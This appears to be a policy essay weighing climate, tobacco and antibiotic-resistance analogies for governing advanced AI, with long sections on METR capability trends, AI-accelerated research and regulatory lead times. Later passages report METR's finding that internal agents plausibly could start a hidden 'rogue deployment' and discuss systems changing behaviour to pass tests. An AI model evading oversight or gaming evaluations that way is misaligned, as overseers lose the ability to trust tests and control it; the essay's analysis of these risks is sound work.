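# Where climate, tobacco and antibiotic-resistance analogies break down for advanced AI

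## Three slow harms and the lessons drawn from them for AI

Climate change, smoking and antimicrobial resistance are slow harms. Each built up over decades from very many small acts, and governments responded long after scientists had described it. People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence often borrow remedies from these cases: an international scientific panel, limits on industry lobbying, taxes, treaties and lawsuits. Advanced AI means systems that match or exceed people at most mental work. Whether the borrowed remedies suit it depends on whether it shares the features that made them work elsewhere. A disanalogy is a difference in one of those features, and most other differences don't matter.

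### The three histories

In England and Wales, recorded deaths from lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947, and doctors disagreed over whether the cause was better diagnosis, car exhaust or tobacco. German researchers had pointed to tobacco in 1939 and 1943, but English-speaking scientists took little notice until much later, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*. Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, compared 709 lung-cancer patients from London hospitals with 709 patients of the same sex and age who had other diseases. Only 0.3 per cent of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, against 4.2 per cent of the other men, and the risk seemed to rise roughly in proportion to the amount smoked. In the United States, the decisive review came in 1964, from a committee appointed by Surgeon General Luther Terry that had read some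 7,000 articles. Terry released its report on a Saturday, partly to limit the effect on the stock market, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. The committee concluded that the effect of cigarettes on lung cancer in men "far outweighs all other factors", as quoted in *Blowing Smoke*, from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society. Congress required warnings on packets the next year, but many other measures took decades. In 1998 the largest American manufacturers settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay more than $200 billion over 25 years, and the World Health Organization's tobacco convention came into force in 2005. By then fewer than 30 per cent of British men smoked, down from 80 per cent in 1950, according to Kinlen (2005) in *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*.

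Some scientists already thought in the 1950s that carbon dioxide might warm the planet dangerously. In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the gas in the atmosphere would raise temperatures by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess the evidence, and in 1992 they signed a United Nations convention at Rio de Janeiro that bound no country to a particular cut. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets, but only for richer countries. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country chooses its own pledge and is supposed to strengthen it every five years. Meanwhile, ways of cutting emissions became cheap. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023, according to a 2023 essay, *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate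 Change*. Even so, 2024 was the first full year above 1.5°C of warming, the more ambitious of the Paris Agreement's two limits. *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (Sprinz, 2026) still treats climate change as the paradigm of a long-term environmental problem.

Antimicrobial resistance develops when microbes evolve to survive the drugs meant to kill them, and using those drugs speeds it up. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned of this in his 1945 Nobel lecture. He imagined a man who treats a sore throat with too little penicillin, breeds resistant bacteria and infects his wife, who dies because penicillin no longer cures the infection. The World Health Organization adopted a global action plan seventy years later, in 2015. A United Nations declaration followed in 2016, and a second in 2024 set a goal of cutting deaths by a tenth by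 2030. Part of the trouble is that rich countries are trying to curb antibiotic use while poorer ones are still negotiating for supplies, as Pitchforth, Smith and colleagues point out in *Global action on antimicrobial resistance*. When they wrote, only Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden were paying into the fund that helps countries carry out their national plans.

### Nine lessons

Pitchforth and colleagues themselves looked to climate change, which they regard as similarly complex, and tobacco control, which they call a relative success, for lessons health officials could apply to antibiotic resistance. Their proposals include a scientific panel modelled on the IPCC, better surveillance of how much antibiotic people use and how resistance spreads, and shared goals that each country pursues in its own way. They also want more attention to social norms. Bans on smoking in public places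 became politically attractive partly because people had learned that smoke harms bystanders and came to see smoking near others as a wrong rather than a private habit.

The IPCC and the tobacco convention also have drawbacks as models for AI. Governments must approve the IPCC's reports by consensus, which has made the reports conservative because new or less tested evidence is more likely to be left out. The drafters of the tobacco convention relied heavily on what several high-income countries were already doing, which made a common global approach harder to maintain.

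Writers on AI draw on the same stock. Nine lessons cover most of what they propose:

1. Create an independent scientific body.
2. Measure early, before the harm is plain to everyone.
3. Force companies to disclose what they know, and keep them out of rule-making.
4. Act before proof is complete.
5. Limit use in order to preserve what is scarce, as doctors hold back last-resort antibiotics.
6. Price the harm, through a tax or tradable permits.
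7. Agree a broad treaty and tighten it every few years.
8. Let disasters win support for rules that would fail in quiet times.
9. Expose denial, and sue.

Many people who apply such lessons to AI come from climate or energy work. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Chatonsky (2026) treats the comparison as a matter of ethics, arguing that humanity has identified two risks on the scale of civilisation and built an elaborate response to only one. An energy-policy researcher writing in the magazine Resources (2026) starts from the economist Martin Weitzman's 2014 argument that a small chance of climate catastrophe is enough to justify strong policy. The researcher says the same reasoning applies to AI, which is "like climate change on steroids": global, possibly irreversible, and much nearer in time. This is the fourth lesson with its premises written out. The catastrophe must be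 very large and its probability more than negligible, but the argument doesn't require a more precise estimate.

*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* focuses more on how the climate movement became able to pass policies than on which policies to copy. Its main example is the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 American law that committed hundreds of billions of dollars to clean energy. Many of the law's well-drafted clauses came from organisations that had spent years working on policy and getting to know politicians, and were ready when Congress was. The essay is lukewarm about the sixth lesson because carbon prices have proved hard to enact and are often full of loopholes, while most progress has come from a patchwork of subsidies, efficiency standards and research grants.

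People inside the climate movement also disagree about the lessons of its history. *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), an essay by a climate campaigner, rejects the eighth lesson outright. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the floods in Pakistan in 2022 brought no change in proportion to the problem. The campaigner agrees with the writer Roman Krznaric that rapid change requires a crisis, a movement that challenges those in power, and ideas ready to replace the old ones, all at the same time. The storms and the ideas existed for years before there was much of a climate movement. So a lesson can be doubtful even before anyone applies it to AI, if it rests on a misreading of the original case.

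### Why a gradual takeoff makes the slow harms look relevant

In a gradual takeoff, AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman over years, not days or weeks. The slow harms offer few lessons for a fast takeoff. If the transition took only a weekend, no expert panel could report and no parliament could vote before it ended, so only safeguards already in place would help.

Several years, by contrast, would allow time for multiple model releases, accidents short of catastrophe, court cases and a couple of elections. Harm could also accumulate through many separate decisions, as it did with cigarettes and coal. With AI, each decision would hand some work or authority to a machine, and none would look decisive on its own. Governments would see evidence and have a chance to act on it, but companies would have good commercial reasons to ask them for delay. Climate change, tobacco and antibiotic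 resistance provide a long, well-documented record of how institutions behave in that position.

But "gradual" here means only that the change isn't overnight, and a gradual takeoff could still be fast. A five-year takeoff would fit three times between the Kyoto and Paris climate agreements. Advice drawn from climate change can depend on how long the takeoff lasts. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* recommended in 2023 that campaigners "play a long game", arguing that the serious risks lay in the middle and long run and that the next few years would bring disruptions society more or less knew how to handle. Three years later, the Resources article puts catastrophic risk within the next several years and concludes that work must start at once. Both reason from climate change, but they differ over how much time there is, which the analogy can't settle.

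### How an argument from analogy works

The guide *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* sets out the bare form using cigarettes. AI, the argument runs, is a technology that might do more harm than good, like cigarettes; governments regulate cigarettes; so they should regulate AI. Write A for AI, B for cigarettes and C for the conclusion that regulation is right:

- B ⇒ C
- A ~ B
- therefore A ⇒ C

The sign ~ means "sufficiently similar in the relevant ways", and the difficulty is deciding which ways are relevant. That depends on why C holds for B. Some feature of cigarettes, through some mechanism, makes regulation sensible. If AI has that feature and the mechanism would work the same way, the conclusion carries over. A difference between AI and cigarettes defeats the argument only if the mechanism needs a feature that AI lacks.

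Cigarette warnings work, to the extent that they do, because the person who reads the warning is the one at risk and can avoid the danger by not smoking. The same reasoning supports a warning on AI products if the worry is that a chatbot will feed a lonely user's delusions, since that user can read the warning and stop, though a deluded user may be less likely to heed it. It doesn't matter here that nobody inhales AI or gets cancer from it. But a warning would not help if a stranger used the same chatbot to break into a hospital's computers, because the patients at risk would never see it and the attacker wouldn't care about it.

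The two versions have the same product, company and warning text, and differ only in the harm. An analogy can therefore hold for one danger from a technology and fail for another, so it makes little sense to ask whether AI is "like" smoking or to count the similarities and differences. A failed analogy also removes only one argument for a conclusion. There may be other good reasons to put warnings on AI products.

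Some uses of a comparison don't require close similarity. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear weapons and nuclear power for guidance on AI. Critics of that comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, is digital and hard to detect, and is built by private companies, among other differences. Hatz found that much of the literature holds up despite these differences, because it takes concepts, warnings or ambitious precedents from nuclear history rather than copying policies. One example is the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, on one reading because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. The warning for AI is that rivals won't accept a scheme that locks in one country's advantage. This warning applies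 because AI also involves rival states and a technological lead, whether or not the technology resembles a bomb. Hatz adds that discovering that a policy which worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI is also a lesson.

### Climate change and AI side by side

Climate change is the slow harm that writers compare most closely with AI, and the two are alike in several ways. Both arise from activity across the whole world economy and have feedback loops that make them hard to forecast. Both are trends that make particular disasters more likely. Warming brings more heatwaves, and the spread of AI through society creates more places where something can go wrong. A country that holds back bears the burden while everyone benefits, which invites free-riding, where countries benefit from others' restraint without holding back themselves. Very large companies have a stake in the outcome of both.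 In both cases many people fear for humanity's survival, including, for AI, many scientists in the field.

The differences are just as easy to find:

| | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific agreement | Strong consensus that warming is real and that people cause it | Open disagreement about the size and nature of the risks |
| What researchers study | One planetary system, largely from universities and public networks | Individual systems, largely from inside private companies |
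| Planning horizon | Often to 2100 | About ten years in most national strategies |
| Prevailing outlook | Living within limits | Expansion and growth |
| Pace of change | Decades to centuries | Years |

Some differences make AI an easier problem than climate change. *Notes from the other existential risk* observes that there are billions of emitters but only a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Rebuilding the energy system costs trillions of dollars, and *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* expects AI safety measures to cost trivially little by comparison, not counting the benefits lost by developing AI more slowly. The same essay also lists differences that make AI the harder problem. Anyone can measure global temperature, but AI capability is hard to measure and AI risk is harder. Clean energy has also started to become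 cheaper than dirty energy, so even people who don't care about the climate now buy it, while there is no sign that safe AI will become cheaper than unsafe AI.

Ojanen (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Governance Problems*, criticizes futures researchers for grouping climate change, infrastructure and new technology together as "long-term problems" without asking how each is spread over space and time. Ojanen compares climate risk and AI risk more systematically, using eight attributes that affect how governments can deal with them: scientific certainty, spatiality, temporality, linearity (whether harm grows in proportion to its cause), path dependence (whether early choices close off later ones), accountability, capacity to address the problem, and costs.

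Ojanen finds that climate change may be a more challenging long-term problem than AI, because it creates a clearer conflict between generations. Much of the cost of cutting emissions falls on people alive now, while much of the benefit goes to children and people not yet born, who can't vote. With AI, the people who would bear the burden of caution can expect to live through the consequences of neglecting it. Either problem could still end in an irreversible state, through climate tipping points or through advanced AI whose goals conflict with human ones, and Ojanen recommends precautionary measures for both.

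The main reply is that a comparison of long-term problems underrates the pace of AI, because harms that a long-range framework would place in the future have already begun. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, which many people took as a warning about autonomous systems. The writer in Resources cites the potential of Anthropic's Mythos model to disrupt power grids and banks. The objection is less to Ojanen's reasoning about generations than to the label "long-term", so the finding and the reply can both be right. If most people who will suffer from a mistake are alive to object to it, the politics should be easier, but only if they have time to notice the mistake and organise. Conflicts of interest between generations slow governments down, and on a short timetable delay does more harm even where nobody's interests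 conflict.

### The case against most AI analogies

Some skeptics go further and would give up most analogies for AI risk. The literature review *AI is Like…* attributes some of the confusion in AI policy to how quickly people adopt metaphors or attack other people's. The stronger complaint is that people mistake illustrations for evidence. A chimpanzee may be charming when young and maul its keeper when grown. Comparing AI training to raising one shows that a well-raised creature could turn dangerous, but not that AI is likely to. People also raise golden retrievers, but someone arguing that AI is dangerous picks the chimpanzee because it suits that conclusion.

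On this view, an analogy can explain an unfamiliar idea, give someone a mental picture, or serve as one case in a reference class, a set of similar cases used to estimate how often something happens. The first two uses prove nothing. The third can support a conclusion, but only after a search for all the relevant cases, including the inconvenient ones. Without that search, the doubters say, it is better to drop the comparison and argue directly from what is known about AI systems.

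The complaint about selection applies to the slow harms, and neither of two answers fully resolves it. The first is that the most advanced systems don't exist yet, so direct argument about them has to extrapolate from something, and a "straightforward" extrapolation from present models is also a comparison, with assumptions that are harder to see. The second is to pair each analogy with a rival and explain why one fits better. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase down the chemicals responsible. An advocate who began from ozone instead would conclude that governments can act within two years of an alarming discovery. Smoking, climate change and antimicrobial resistance come up in arguments about AI largely because governments were late in all three, so they can't show how often governments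 are late. They can still show the steps that lead to delay, whether or not they are typical.

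## How fast AI changes and how slowly institutions learn

People who call AI fast may be referring to the speed of change in capability (what the best systems can do), use (how many people and organisations rely on those systems, and for what work) or harm (the damage that results). A model can become far more capable in a year when hardly any hospital changes how it works, and a system that has stopped improving can do increasing damage as more people use it. People debating whether regulators can keep up often switch from one of these speeds to another.

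In the slow harms, capability hardly changed. Cigarettes in 1947 were much the same product as in 1922, but more people smoked them and, after a long delay, more people died. Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose fifteenfold over those 25 years, doubling roughly every six years and four months. If officials had spent six years on a rule, deaths would have nearly doubled by the time they finished, but the rule would still have fitted the product.

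Slow change also gave governments time to pass a rule, watch what happened and correct it, which is more or less what Britain did with penicillin.

### Penicillin, from the first resistance to the Swann report

*Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk* (Stewart, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, compares the history of penicillin with AI. Researchers first encountered penicillin-resistant infections in 1942, during early clinical trials. The bacterium was *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of wound and blood infections, and laboratory work soon showed that repeated exposure to the drug was enough to make it resistant. By the time Fleming warned about resistance in his 1945 Nobel lecture, scientists had known about it for three years and had a good explanation for it in natural selection. Hospitals began using penicillin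 widely on civilians that same year. Within a few years, most *S. aureus* infections in hospitals were resistant, though resistant strains were still rare outside them.

Britain acted quickly. In 1947 the government consulted Fleming and three other experts, and the Minister of Health, Aneurin Bevan, told Parliament that they unanimously saw grave dangers in unrestricted sale. One member objected that penicillin was neither a poison nor a dangerous drug, so controlling it would be "a novel step". Parliament passed the Penicillin Act. The United States had made antibiotics prescription-only by 1953, partly because of the same dangers. The controls were badly needed, since manufacturers in the 1940s were putting penicillin into lozenges, snuff, lipstick and toothpaste.

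In 1949 researchers found by accident that antibiotics make livestock grow faster, a use the 1947 debate had not allowed for. American farmers began adding antibiotics to feed at once, and the United States licensed the feed in 1951. Two years later the British Parliament amended its own Act to allow it too. Members seem to have known about the risk of resistance, and one asked whether "we have all gone mad to want to give penicillin to pigs". Stewart leaves open whether Parliament misjudged the risk, predicted badly, or put short-term profit first. In 1969 the Swann report, commissioned by the British government, concluded that antibiotic feed was contributing to resistance and called for a partial ban.

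The correction took sixteen years. Stewart thinks that was quick enough to avoid the worst, because resistance spread slowly. Two other things helped. Scientists could breed resistant bacteria in a dish and trace particular strains from patient to patient, so the mechanism was never in much doubt. Drug companies also kept finding new antibiotics through the 1950s, so a doctor whose penicillin failed usually had something else to try.

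Britain's response was arguably too slow, though. By the late 1960s more than 80 per cent of *S. aureus* infections were resistant to penicillin, both in and outside hospitals, so the drug had largely stopped working against that bacterium in Britain before the Swann committee reported. Substitute drugs made the delay bearable, but their discovery slowed at about the same time. Evidence about resistance also came more slowly than it had to. Stewart found no study that measured resistance outside hospitals before 1957, and the bacteriologist Mary Barber's trials of restricted antibiotic use within a hospital went largely unnoticed.

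Stewart compares antibiotic resistance with AI on five features. The two look alike in the length of the warning. Fleming warned of resistance at least twenty years before it became urgent, if the urgency dates from the late 1960s, and the first Singularity Summit, a conference about superhuman AI, took place in 2006. Stewart judges that antibiotic resistance was the easier problem on the other features. It was less novel, and predicting it took fewer doubtful steps, because natural selection was better established than any theory of how a superhuman machine would behave. Scientists also agreed more about resistance than they do about AI. In a 2022 survey, 18 per cent of machine-learning experts thought that the alignment problem, which is how to get AI to pursue what people intend, was either not real or not important.

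The fifth feature is feedback, the chance to make mistakes and learn from them. Stewart thought antibiotics had a large advantage over AI here. The size of that advantage depends partly on how quickly AI develops, which the study did not examine.

### The growth that a lead time allows

The lead time of a rule is the time between the recognition of a harm and a rule that measurably changes behaviour. Suppose capability doubles every *d* months and the lead time is *L* months. Then *L/d* is the number of doublings that fit into the wait, and by the time the rule takes effect capability has grown by a factor of

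2^(L/d)

It is hard to find a value for *d* because capability has no natural unit. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, that range from one-second choices to projects of about thirty hours. The researchers paid skilled people to do many of the tasks and recorded how long each took. They then gave the tasks to 13 AI models released between 2019 and 2025 and estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model would succeed 50% of the time. The time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about 50 minutes in early 2025.

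The tobacco convention took about six years to go from the World Health Assembly's decision to draft it, in 1999, to its entry into force in 2005. If an AI treaty took as long and *d* stayed at seven months, the time horizon would double a little over ten times, growing about 1,250-fold, before the treaty took effect.

More recent estimates show faster growth. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and refitted the trend. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. METR's results file of April 2026, which the writer Dror Poleg charts, puts the post-2023 figure at about 129 days. At that rate, six years would bring seventeen doublings, an increase of about 130,000 times.

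Atmospheric carbon dioxide, by contrast, changes slowly. Its average concentration at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii rose 4 per cent in six years, from about 409 parts per million in 2018 to 425 in 2024. The atmosphere would have changed little while diplomats negotiated a climate treaty over that period.

| Lead time | Time horizon, doubling every 7 months | Time horizon, doubling every 129 days | Carbon dioxide in the air |
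|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 6 times | 19 times | up 1% |
| 3 years | 35 times | 360 times | up 2% |
| 6 years | 1,250 times | 130,000 times | up 4% |

The formula also gives the longest acceptable lead time for a given amount of growth. Someone who could accept tenfold growth before a rule takes effect needs a lead time below about 3.3 doublings, which is 23 months at the slower rate and 14 months at the faster one.

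### What the extrapolation cannot show

The larger numbers in that table don't correspond to anything anyone could observe. The newsletter Understanding AI lists METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, as 12 hours. Multiplying that by 130,000 gives a software task that would take one person nearly eight centuries of work. Nobody can time a person on such a task, and it isn't clear that a single task of that length means anything.

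Small errors in the doubling time *d* also produce large errors in the result, because *d* is in the exponent. Shortening *d* from seven months to 129 days, a cut of less than half, raises the six-year result a hundredfold. Some of the difference between METR's doubling times comes from the choice of tasks rather than from the models. The January revision alone shortened the post-2023 figure from 165 days to 131, mostly by lowering the scores of old models and raising those of new ones.

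The measurements are least reliable at the task lengths current models have reached. The enlarged set has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Opus 4.6 has an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

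METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times come from people new to the material. Kwa and colleagues also tested models on repairs to METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these repairs as the staff who maintained the code, so the measured length of a task depends heavily on who does it. Models did worse on messier tasks, but their scores on those tasks were rising at a similar rate to their scores on less messy ones, which suggests that messiness delays the trend more than it slows it.

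The most serious limit is that task length doesn't measure danger. A model that can finish a two-day job isn't twice as dangerous as one that can finish a one-day job, and may be no more dangerous if the job is fixing spreadsheets. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, directly warms the planet. Setting 4 per cent beside 1,250-fold therefore compares how fast two quantities change, not how large their risks are. The explosive shape also depends on the unit, because progress that doubles task length at regular intervals is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

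The doublings do measure fairly well how soon a technical rule goes out of date. The best example is METR's own test, which it published in March 2025 and had to enlarge ten months later. Four months after that, METR was warning that the strongest models had outgrown it. METR is a small specialist group and could revise its test without holding hearings or satisfying member states. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes much the same problem with a forecast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours, and Cotra thought the guess much too conservative. A law that named a particular test and score would have become outdated in the same way.

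### Whether the pace is itself rising

These calculations all hold *d* fixed, but it may be shrinking, because AI companies now use AI to do AI research. In April 2026, the research group Epoch AI compared trends on four measures of capability in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. It traced the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

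The most detailed evidence, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers one company. METR's staff had access to Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They saw internal data on training, computing power, headcount and unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

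METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, measured on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other choices of method give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other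 causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, later called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International (November 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile. At the least, DeepMind's October figures show that having AI write most of the code needn't make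 a company's models improve faster.

If overall AI progress doubled in speed, that would imply a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much larger. Cotra took no part in METR's investigation and did not see the redacted version. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate while total progress doubles, methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two and a half to three times as fast. Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a standard economic model where those two matter about equally, the speed-up in researchers' work is the square of the speed-up in methods, which gives four to nine times after allowing for uncertainty. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers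 use up the easy ones, and Cotra's rough final guess is ten times. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, had estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times.

Every step in that reasoning is disputable, especially the equal weighting. But if the figure of ten is even roughly right, people at the companies now do in a month what used to take most of a year, while parliamentary committees meet no more often than before. Regulators can use AI too, and it would help them read and draft, but it wouldn't shorten consultation periods or election cycles.

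Faster research also delays recognition of the problem. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one step up with Anthropic's Mythos. The unreleased models make that view untenable. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models had posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. Lead time starts when somebody recognises the problem, and here the people best placed to do so may have been months late. Governments had only what the company chose to publish.

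### The argument that adoption sets the pace

There is a serious case that this arithmetic measures the wrong speed. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. The idea goes back to the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They described it as transformative but "normal", in the sense that it isn't a separate species with a will of its own.

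Their example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years. Banks, courts and schools may face similar delays. A model twice as good would shorten few of the steps needed before it changes how they work. Somebody still has to buy it, fit it into the work, retrain the staff and settle who is liable when it fails.

These writers already expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, so a steeper graph doesn't answer them. They also doubt how much the graphs reveal, because most tests use tasks with checkable answers and they see a "growing chasm" between performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they and their collaborators had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results.

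If they are right, the *d* in the formula should be the doubling time of use. If use in some risky field doubled every two years, a six-year lead time would mean eightfold growth instead of 1,250-fold, and the gap between AI and the slow harms would be much smaller. Cigarettes and antibiotics also did their damage through use. The institutions that slow adoption would also produce the feedback Stewart found in the penicillin case, because each hospital or bank that tried a system early would show the others what went wrong.

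So the objection is largely right about harm from ordinary use. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice does damage in proportion to the number of people who ask it, and regulators can watch that number rise.

It doesn't cover harm that doesn't require wide adoption. A single criminal could use a model to break into a power company, even if the company itself had not adopted AI. Kapoor and colleagues would probably accept this, since they assume powerful models will be widely available and want society to become more resilient for that reason.

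Slow adoption by customers such as hospitals is less likely to delay dangers that arise inside a laboratory before release, because there the developer is the only adopter. It can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model runs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents in use inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. Starting such a deployment is far easier than keeping it going against determined opposition.

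The best reply is that a laboratory is an organisation too, with queues for computing power and managers who must decide which experiments to run. DeepMind's finding that people still had to contribute to most code changes is evidence of this friction. Lorica reports that METR looked for the same friction at Anthropic and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. AI companies are also very unusual organisations, with enthusiastic staff, few outside rules and a strong commercial reason to remove whatever slows them down. A frontier developer may well adopt in weeks what hospitals would take decades to adopt.

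Rules about how AI is used can lag behind its use, as they did with cigarettes, and the harm from the delay grows fairly slowly. But rules about what happens inside laboratories have to be in force before the capability they concern exists, because there is no slow spread through society during which to write them.

### Which rules could arrive in time

AI law already has long lead times. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, were to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force six days before that date postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier of the new dates is six years and eight months after the proposal.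 During the sixteen-month delay to December 2027 alone, METR's time horizon would grow fivefold at the slower rate and about fourteenfold at the faster.

The growth has been measured for part of that wait. The model behind the first ChatGPT could manage software tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds, while Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks that take 12 hours, 1,440 times as long. The Commission made its proposal nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to add duties for general-purpose models partway through the process because the original proposal had none.

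American proposals are quicker on paper. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where the adoption argument is weakest. Most of its measures would not start until 18 months after the bill became law, as Transformer noted in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

The table below shows how much of a takeoff would remain after each rule came into effect, if work on the rule began on the takeoff's first day. The entry for the SAFE AI Act is based on the optimistic assumption that Congress passes it that same day.

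| Rule and starting point | Time needed | Left of a 2-year takeoff | Left of a 5-year takeoff | Left of a 15-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft SAFE AI Act, from passage | 18 months | 6 months | 3½ years | 13½ years |
| Penicillin Act, from Fleming's Nobel lecture | about 2 years | almost none | 3 years | 13 years |
| Tobacco convention, from the decision to draft it | about 6 years | none | none | 9 years |
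| EU high-risk duties, from the first proposal | 6 years 8 months | none | none | 8 years 4 months |
| Penicillin in animal feed, from approval to the call for a ban | 16 years | none | none | none |

In a two-year takeoff, almost everything depends on rules already in force, powers officials already hold, and commitments companies have already made. Anthropic, for example, has a policy with a threshold that is met when AI has doubled the pace of progress. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A company can make such a declaration quickly, but it also largely decides what happens next.

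In five years, legislators could pass a national statute and perhaps amend it once, if they moved about as fast as the 1947 Parliament. A treaty would come too late unless negotiators had started before the takeoff. Fifteen years would leave time for a treaty and some experience of how it worked, but not enough to repeat the penicillin sequence, in which Parliament made an exception, waited for evidence and heard the case for narrowing it.

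A rule's lead time is better measured as a share of the takeoff than in calendar time, because a shorter takeoff packs the same change into fewer years. Suppose, for simplicity, that twenty evenly spaced doublings of some capability separate human-level from far superhuman AI. An 18-month wait would use up fifteen of them in a two-year takeoff, six in a five-year one and two in a fifteen-year one, so capability would grow about 33,000-fold, 64-fold or fourfold before the rule took effect. By this measure, a legislature that halves its lead time gains as much as if the takeoff had lasted twice as long.

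The doublings probably wouldn't be evenly spaced. If AI speeds up AI research, more of them would come near the end. That would help a slow legislature, because less would have changed by the time it passed its rule. But it would also crowd the later changes into the final months, when officials would most need time to find out that the rule was wrong.

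## A hazard that can respond to being governed

Officials find out that a rule is wrong by measuring its effects. This is fairly straightforward with climate change, because the amount of carbon dioxide in the air over Mauna Loa does not depend on whether anyone samples it. An AI system, however, may behave differently because someone is testing it, and a capable enough system could change its behavior in order to pass the test. That would require strategic agency, the capacity to anticipate what others will do and choose actions accordingly, including actions that defeat a safeguard.

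Strategic agency requires making a prediction about someone else and basing a choice on it. It doesn't require consciousness or ill will. A chess program has strategic agency only within chess, where it picks each move by working out the likely replies.

### Reacting to a policy before it starts

An easy way to spot strategic agency is to look at what changes between a policy's announcement and its first day. Suppose a government announces in June that a carbon tax will begin in January. Drillers and motorists may change their plans, but the atmosphere doesn't react to the announcement itself. Warming has feedbacks that can make a policy fall short of its target, such as when melting ice uncovers dark water that absorbs more heat. But these feedbacks depend on temperature and would work the same way if no government existed.

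Bacteria do not respond to plans to use a drug. If a hospital decides in June to change its standard antibiotic in January, natural selection favours strains resistant to the new drug only once doctors use it or a related one.

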